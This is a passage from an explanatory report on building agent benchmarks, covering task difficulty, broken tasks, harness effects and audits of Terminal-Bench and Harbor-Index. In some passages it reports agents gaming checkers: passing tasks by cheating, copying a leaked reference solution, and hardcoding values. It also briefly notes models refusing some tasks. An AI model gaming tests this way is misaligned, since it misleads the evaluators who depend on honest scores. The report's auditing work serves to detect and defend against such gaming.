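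Even among exposed runs, pooling different faults can hide a relationship. Agents that noticed a fault recovered 55.6% of the time and those that didn't recovered 55.7%, but the two groups faced a different mix of faults. Agents often missed wrong values, which seldom changed the end state, and usually noticed missing tools, which often changed it. When Kraishan compared runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high for agents that noticed. When the comparison also accounted for the model, the ratio fell to 1.3 and the association could be due to chance.

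### Longer sequences and harder conversations

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of difficulty. Structural difficulty comes from properties of the tool-call sequence that solves the task, such as its length and how many calls change data. Interaction difficulty comes from everything around that sequence, such as an ambiguous request, misleading records or an uncooperative customer.

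Most designers write a scenario and then work out which tools it needs. TASTE, an automated method published in May 2026, starts with the tools:

1. A simple statistical model generates thousands of tool sequences, learning from a language model's verdicts on which ones are plausible.
2. A clustering program groups similar sequences and picks a representative of each group.
3. A language model turns each chosen sequence into a base task with clear, step-by-step instructions.
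4. Another model makes the task harder without changing the sequence, for example by adding a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

Because the base task and the harder version have the same solution, comparing them isolates the effect of interaction difficulty. The size of that effect depends on which model writes the harder version. In airline and retail tasks, success rates were 36% to 55% lower on versions written by Gemini 3 and 16% to 37% lower on those written by GPT-5.2. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of ambiguous requests from that of misleading records, since one harder version can contain both.

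The evidence on structural difficulty is weaker because it compares different tasks, and long tasks may differ from short ones in more than length. Success rates were 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long sequences than on tasks with short ones, and 16 to 31 points lower on tasks with a high share of write calls than on tasks made up mostly of reads.

Keren and colleagues' headline comparison, between their new tasks and a corrected version of τ²-bench, changes both kinds of difficulty at once. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer:

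| Domain | Calls in the reference solution | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 2.8 → 11.4 | 82 → 56% |
| Retail | 4.8 → 10.7 | 87 → 55% |
| Telecom (write calls only) | 4.5 → 6.5 | 94 → 61% |

The airline solutions became four times as long and the telecom solutions less than one and a half times as long, yet the telecom score fell further, so length doesn't fully explain the drop. The paper's summary reports a fall from 82–94% to 28–61%, but the 28% is the rate at which the agent passed an airline task in all three attempts. The original figure on that measure was 68%.

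### Predicting which tasks are hard

Instead of altering tasks, researchers can look for properties that hard tasks share. They first need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which agents happened to attempt each task. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, provides one. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and in its simplest form the chance of success is

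*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty β succeeds half the time. If θ is 1.39 higher than β, it succeeds 80% of the time. A program finds the values of θ and β that best fit a table of passes and failures.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied this theory to four coding benchmarks in *Agent Psychometrics* (April 2026). They used the problem statement, code repository, reference solution and tests to predict the difficulty of tasks left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

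| Benchmark | Agent's average score only | With task properties | Fitted to all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Task properties help predict difficulty, but they leave out much of what makes a task hard. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with no results, at 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO. Ge and colleagues note that their results are predictive, so they can't tell whether a property makes tasks hard or only accompanies something that does. They suggest a paired comparison, using tasks built to differ in one property.

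The simple model also assumes that one number can describe an agent, so it ranks agents in the same order on every task. In behavioural tests, the order often changes from task to task. In *ClawForge*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than GPT-5.3-Codex at continuing interrupted workflows and much worse at replacing stale items.

Using the item response model also changes what counts as an interaction between features. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks with none of three features and 80% of tasks with any one of them. For tasks with all three, the predicted score is 50% if the losses are added in percentage points, 57% if the proportions are multiplied, and 15% if the features' difficulties are added in the model. An actual score of 40% would be lower than the first two predictions but higher than the third.

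*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) extends this kind of prediction to 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks. It also uses the prediction errors, because a task that is much harder than predicted may be infeasible or have a faulty checker, and one that is much easier may be familiar to the models.

Another analysis from 2026 used tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI progress partly by how long tasks take human experts. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and answered about 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent could easily check its score or needed a new idea. The answers did little to explain why four models did better or worse than the human completion time predicted.

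The three properties chosen in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In a wider set, only one property, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. This doesn't show that such properties are unimportant. The tasks varied little because all were software tasks that a program could grade, and yes-or-no answers are crude. Many of the properties also tend to occur together.

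A fall in scores also doesn't show how a feature affects an agent. In *LiveClawBench*, Long and colleagues found that leaving a task's goal unstated caused one of the largest drops in score but changed the trajectories comparatively little. Agents followed a sensible-looking procedure towards an incomplete goal. When conditions changed during a task, agents often kept working without accounting for the new state.

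### The harness can change the result

A feature may be hard for a model in one harness and easy in another. The May 2026 post recommends reporting separate scores for the model alone, the model with a minimal harness, and the full product. It adds that if a minimal harness raises the score to 100%, the tasks probably test formatting and the spelling of arguments.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. GLM-5.3 met every requirement in 35.8% of tasks with the OpenCode harness and 22.3% with Codex. No harness was best for all ten models.

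They also labelled 71 tasks as requiring recovery from errors. This table shows OpenCode's average score minus that of another harness, Goose, for four of the models:

| Model | Recovery tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −3.8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +16.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +43.5 | +37.7 |

OpenCode seems especially good at supporting recovery with Gemma, but the other models don't show a consistent pattern, so testing only Gemma could mislead a designer. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a difference on any single task could be luck.

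They warn that their labels are not isolated interventions, so tasks with a given label may also differ from the others in other ways. Agents using OpenCode averaged 82.9 out of 100 on the recovery tasks and about 67 on all the general tasks. Needing to recover presumably didn't make the tasks easier, so the recovery tasks must have been easier in other ways. Measuring how the need to recover affects scores would require versions of the same tasks without the errors.

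Ge and colleagues found that adding one number for the model and one for the harness predicts results well. For new pairings of familiar models and harnesses, AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 0.949 of a predictor fitted to all the results. This is compatible with the large differences in *Harness-Bench*, because AUC mostly reflects the broad ordering of agents and tasks, and a prediction can get that ordering right while missing a severe problem in one pairing.

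For example, in 261 inspected runs, Qwen called tools that didn't exist 69 times with Goose and never with OpenCode. Of those calls, 68 were to `read` or `read_file`, but Goose reads text files through its command line. Other models switched to the command line, while Qwen sometimes left the work unfinished even after regaining access to the files.

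## Telling a hard task from a broken one

An agent can also fail because something is wrong with the task. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, describe tasks with the first three faults below, and Bercovich describes the fourth:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing instruction | A coding task requires the exact wording of an error message that the instructions don't give |
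| Wrong checker | The reference answer to a database question comes from a faulty distance formula, so an agent that uses the right formula fails |
| Unstable environment | The result of a test depends on the year in which it runs |
| Fussy output rules | The agent writes an amount with a dollar sign, and the checker accepts only a bare number |

In all four cases, a capable agent can do the work and still score zero, so the pass rate looks the same as for a task that is too hard.

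### Conceptual and clerical difficulty

Bercovich distinguishes conceptual difficulty from clerical difficulty. A task is conceptually hard if the agent struggles to find an approach, reason about the problem or work out what went wrong. It is clerically hard if the agent solves the problem but gets the form of the answer wrong, for example by putting a list inside a named field when the checker expects the list alone.

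Making a task bigger doesn't make it conceptually harder. If an agent can extract text from ten images, testing it on a hundred adds little. Bercovich also finds a half-hour run more interesting when the agent spends it working on the problem rather than waiting for a program to compile.

Whether a formatting error matters depends on what the test is for. In software that sends payments to a bank, a stray dollar sign could be a serious bug. A designer who cares about the format should specify it in the instructions, and can score it separately to measure how often agents get it wrong.

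How hard a task is for people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for agents. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but it can fail to operate an interactive text menu. Bercovich therefore recommends trying every task on several strong models and examining how they fail.

### Five checks on one task

Suppose `lookup_order` is permanently unavailable and returns an error message with instructions to use `find_customer` instead. That tool requires an email address, but the customer has given only an order number. The agent can't get the address from any other tool, and there is no simulated customer to ask. Every agent fails because the task is impossible, but the designer might conclude that agents are bad at changing strategy. Five checks can expose this kind of flaw.

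The designer should first run a reference solution with the fault switched on. Here the script calls `find_customer` with the right address, gets the shipping date from `list_shipments` and passes, but only because the designer copied the address from the data file, which the agent can't see. Bercovich checks tasks for this kind of hidden knowledge and expects a reference solution to investigate before it acts. If the script had to find the address with the agent's tools, it would get stuck, and the designer would see that the fallback doesn't work.

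If a task requires a date that the agent can't get, an honest agent will score zero. The designer might respond by accepting any answer without a date, but an empty answer would then pass too, and an agent that does nothing should fail. The checker should instead require the agent to report that it couldn't get the date. A second version of the task in which the date is available would catch agents that always report that they couldn't get it.

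Next, the designer repairs the task by adding the email address to the customer's message, then tries several correct solutions. One agent might use `find_customer` while another uses the carrier's tracking tool, and agents might write the date as "20 May" or "2026-05-20". All of these should pass unless the instructions rule them out. Bercovich has seen tests that checked whether a particular software library was installed, even though the task never asked for it.

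Repeated runs can then reveal an unstable environment. If the customer database sometimes starts too slowly and the reference solution passes eight times in ten, an agent that does everything right will also fail about a fifth of the time. A correct solution's output can also vary between runs. In one of Bercovich's own tasks, a program learns the meanings of words and should complete an analogy with "king". He ran it 25 times, and the expected word ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th among the program's answers, so a checker that accepted only the top ten would have failed some runs by chance.

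Finally, the designer should read the failed trajectories. Bercovich suggests running a task five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In the broken version of the shop task, all five agents would try `find_customer`, look for the address and report that they couldn't find it, which is the right thing to do.

A shared failure can come from a real weakness as well as from a broken task. GPT-5, for example, sometimes opened a text editor called nano and couldn't work out how to use it. One way to tell which is to supply the missing information as a hint and run the task again. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes a plan to automate this by having a judge model guess why an agent failed, add a matching hint and check whether the result improves. A good hint would also help with a hard task, so the designer still has to ask whether the agent could have found the information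 itself.

A deliberately impossible task, like those in ImpossibleBench, needs a different reference solution, one that reports the problem and passes.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* turned checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025. The researchers drew on their own experience, earlier reports of flaws and a review of 17 widely used benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

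- Task validity: an agent should be able to complete the task if it has the ability being tested, and only then. The shop task with the useless fallback fails this requirement.
- Outcome validity: the checker should pass a run if the agent completed the task, and only then.
- Reporting: developers should disclose any flaws they can't remove and explain how to interpret the scores.

Many of the checklist's items are practical steps for developers, such as stating which tool versions the agent has, clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers away from the agent and freezing the environment at release. The checklist also recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If an agent keeps failing easy tasks, one of them may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut.

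The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. These flaws can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. (Reporting a true score of 20% as 40% would be an error of that size.)

The measured errors varied widely. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, was off by only 5.2%. A count of failed checklist items therefore doesn't show how inaccurate a score is.

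In a well-known example, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

The researchers used the checklist to correct CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overstatement of performance by 33 percentage points.

Terminal-Bench (2026) reported in May that its maintainers had fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine depended on outside software that had changed since the release. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for a query in a different database language. After the repairs, every task was solvable by at least one current agent, including those that had looked impossible.

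In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents before and after these repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. Broken tasks can therefore distort agents' scores more than their ranking, at least when the tasks affect most agents alike.

### Tasks that agents can pass by cheating

A broken task can also be too easy. Terminal Wrench, by Bercovich and others, audited five public terminal benchmarks and found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks by cheating. It collects 331 such tasks and 3,632 recorded runs.

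This figure shows how many tasks were open to cheating, not how often agents cheat. The audit grew out of Bercovich's test for new Terminal-Bench tasks, in which agents are told to look for a way to cheat. An agent with ordinary instructions may never try, but scores that depend on agents not looking are hard to trust, and the risk grows as agents get better at finding weaknesses.

### From 6,627 candidates to 82 tasks

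Harbor-Index, released in September 2026, is an attempt to collect tasks that are hard for good reasons. Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, all converted to run in the same software, and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 6,627 |
| Keep tasks that three leading models solved in at most 6 of 18 runs | 1,311 |
| Automated audit by Gemini 3 Flash | 307 |
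| Review by 14 people with relevant experience | More than 110 |
| Selection by three senior reviewers | 100 |
| Repeated audits and repairs | 82 |

The automated audit required that every test follow from the instructions or the environment, and that the difficulty come from something like reasoning or expert knowledge, not from formatting or unstated limits.

To test the auditor, Gemini, Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the audit on 74 tasks. Both models accepted 16 tasks, Opus alone accepted five, and neither accepted the other 53. Shi and colleagues preferred Gemini because it was more cautious, but it may have discarded some sound tasks. It also let many broken ones through, since human reviewers later rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

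One rejected task, from SWE-bench Pro, required specific labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned. In another, from CRUST-Bench, an agent could pass by hardcoding a value instead of calculating it. In all four Gaia2 tasks that reached the reviewers, the agent ran out of time waiting for events that never happened. The software that converted those tasks for Harbor caused this, so the reviewers' figure reflects both conversion errors and flaws in the original benchmarks.

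The reviewers could repair some tasks. In FeatureBench, the agent's files included the reference solution, and stronger models had been copying it until the reviewers removed it. In SkillsBench, correct spreadsheets had failed because the checker compared them with out-of-date values. The reviewers dropped tasks that they couldn't repair or that became too easy once repaired.

Nine models then attempted the 82 tasks, once in each of two harnesses. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 28.0% with the Codex harness. A judge model reviewed 1,414 of the runs:

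| Judge's verdict | Runs |
|---|---|
| Genuine success | 134 |
| Success by cheating the checker | 9 |
| Failure caused by the infrastructure or the checker | 39 |
| Out of time or tokens, with no answer | 444 |
| Nearly right | 361 |
| Far from right | 427 |

By this count, the checkers gave the right verdict in about 97% of runs, partly because most runs were clear failures. The 39 unfair failures are few compared with the 1,232 genuine ones, but they equal more than a quarter of the number of genuine successes (134). If all 39 had passed, the average pass rate would have been about 13% instead of 10%.

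The 444 runs without an answer are also hard to interpret. For any task that at least one model could solve, the team set the time limit at 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, compared with 31% to 46% for the models with downloadable weights. The downloadable models took about as many steps, but each step took longer. Terminal-Bench defends the limits by saying that users want quick results, which is reasonable if the score is meant to include speed. But some of these failures may come from slow servers.

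A task can also be sound in one harness and broken in another. Terminus-2, one of the two harnesses compared, can't show images to the model. On tasks that required reading a picture, the two harnesses gave different results in 13 cases, and Terminus-2 failed in 12 of them.

### Terminal-Bench 3.0 and its successor

Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 tasks. The original call for Terminal-Bench contributions aimed for 100 tasks, with the best models solving at most 30%. Its rubric bases difficulty on what a human expert finds hard and excludes anything an average undergraduate could solve in a few days.

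Before accepting each task, reviewers ran the reference solution, leading agents and an agent that tried to cheat, and experts checked whether the tests matched the instructions. Scale AI contributors to Terminal-Bench write that reviewers kept a task only if agents failed for lack of ability, not because of unclear instructions or a broken environment. The contributors found conceptual failures in Bercovich's sense: agents often carried out a method well but chose the wrong one, and sometimes derived a correct solution but rejected it after further reasoning.

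A careful review before release evidently doesn't find every fault. Of the 74 tasks, 19 needed repairs by the time version 4.0 appeared in August. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also removed eight tasks. Two had become too easy, models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

The new version also gives agents eight hours per task, so the leading models rarely run out of time. Harbor-Index takes almost the opposite approach, but some evidence supports the longer limit. When Buchanan and colleagues moved OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus-2 on version 2.1, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap closed once the agents had more time, so the short limit had made Terminus-2 look less capable than it was.

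The table shows six models' scores on three versions of Terminal-Bench. The scores for 2.1 and 3.0 come from the benchmark's launch results, and those for 4.0 come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page by Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
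| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Version 3.0 separates the models better than 2.1 did. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on 3.0. The move to 4.0 changed scores unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were almost tied on 3.0, but Fable 5 was about seven points ahead on 4.0. Each model's score has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the gap is uncertain, but the old time limits may have lowered Fable 5's score on 3.0.

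Newer models already score much higher on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 later raised the best score on version 3.0 to 42.7%, according to Snorkel AI, and Claude Opus 5.5 has reached 64.8% on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which reports the evaluator's own runs, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in late November 2026 with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Most of the rise from 34% must come from better models, because older models' scores rose far less when the version changed.

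### Does filtering by failure bias the final set?

Keeping only the tasks that models fail increases the share of broken ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken so that no solution can pass, and models also fail 150 of the 950 sound tasks. Keeping only the failures leaves 200 tasks and raises the broken share from 5% to 25%, so a filter like Harbor-Index's needs a thorough audit afterward.

Filtering also keeps some tasks because the agents had bad luck. If agents solve a task half the time, a filter that keeps tasks solved in at most 6 of 18 independent runs still has about a 12% chance of keeping it. Fresh runs would show that the task is easier than it looked.

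The filter can also disadvantage the models used in it. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed, then included Gemini in the final comparison. Gemini scored 13.4% with its own harness, against 28.0% for GPT-5.5, and selection may explain part of that gap. The effect is limited because the filter pooled all three models' results, so a task would still have qualified if Gemini always solved it and the others never did. GPT-5.5 may also share some weaknesses with GPT-5.4, in which case the filter would have disadvantaged it too. Selection can't explain why Gemini beat GLM 5.2, which scored 8.5% with its main harness and wasn't used in the filter.

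A low score on a filtered benchmark doesn't show how much ordinary work agents can do. No model exceeded 30% on Harbor-Index, largely because of how the team chose the tasks. Such a benchmark is better suited to comparing new models that weren't used to select the tasks. Developers can reduce the selection bias by filtering with one group of models and reporting results for another, and by also publishing scores on a random sample of the original tasks.

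Keeping only the tasks an agent fails also distorts measurements of a task feature. Suppose an agent recovers from a timeout 70% of the time on each of 100 tasks. The designer runs each task once and keeps the 30 or so that the agent fails. The measured recovery rate on those tasks is zero, but a second set of runs would bring it back to about 70%. To measure the effect of the timeout, the designer should select sound tasks regardless of how the agent handles the timeout, then compare runs with and without it on all of them.
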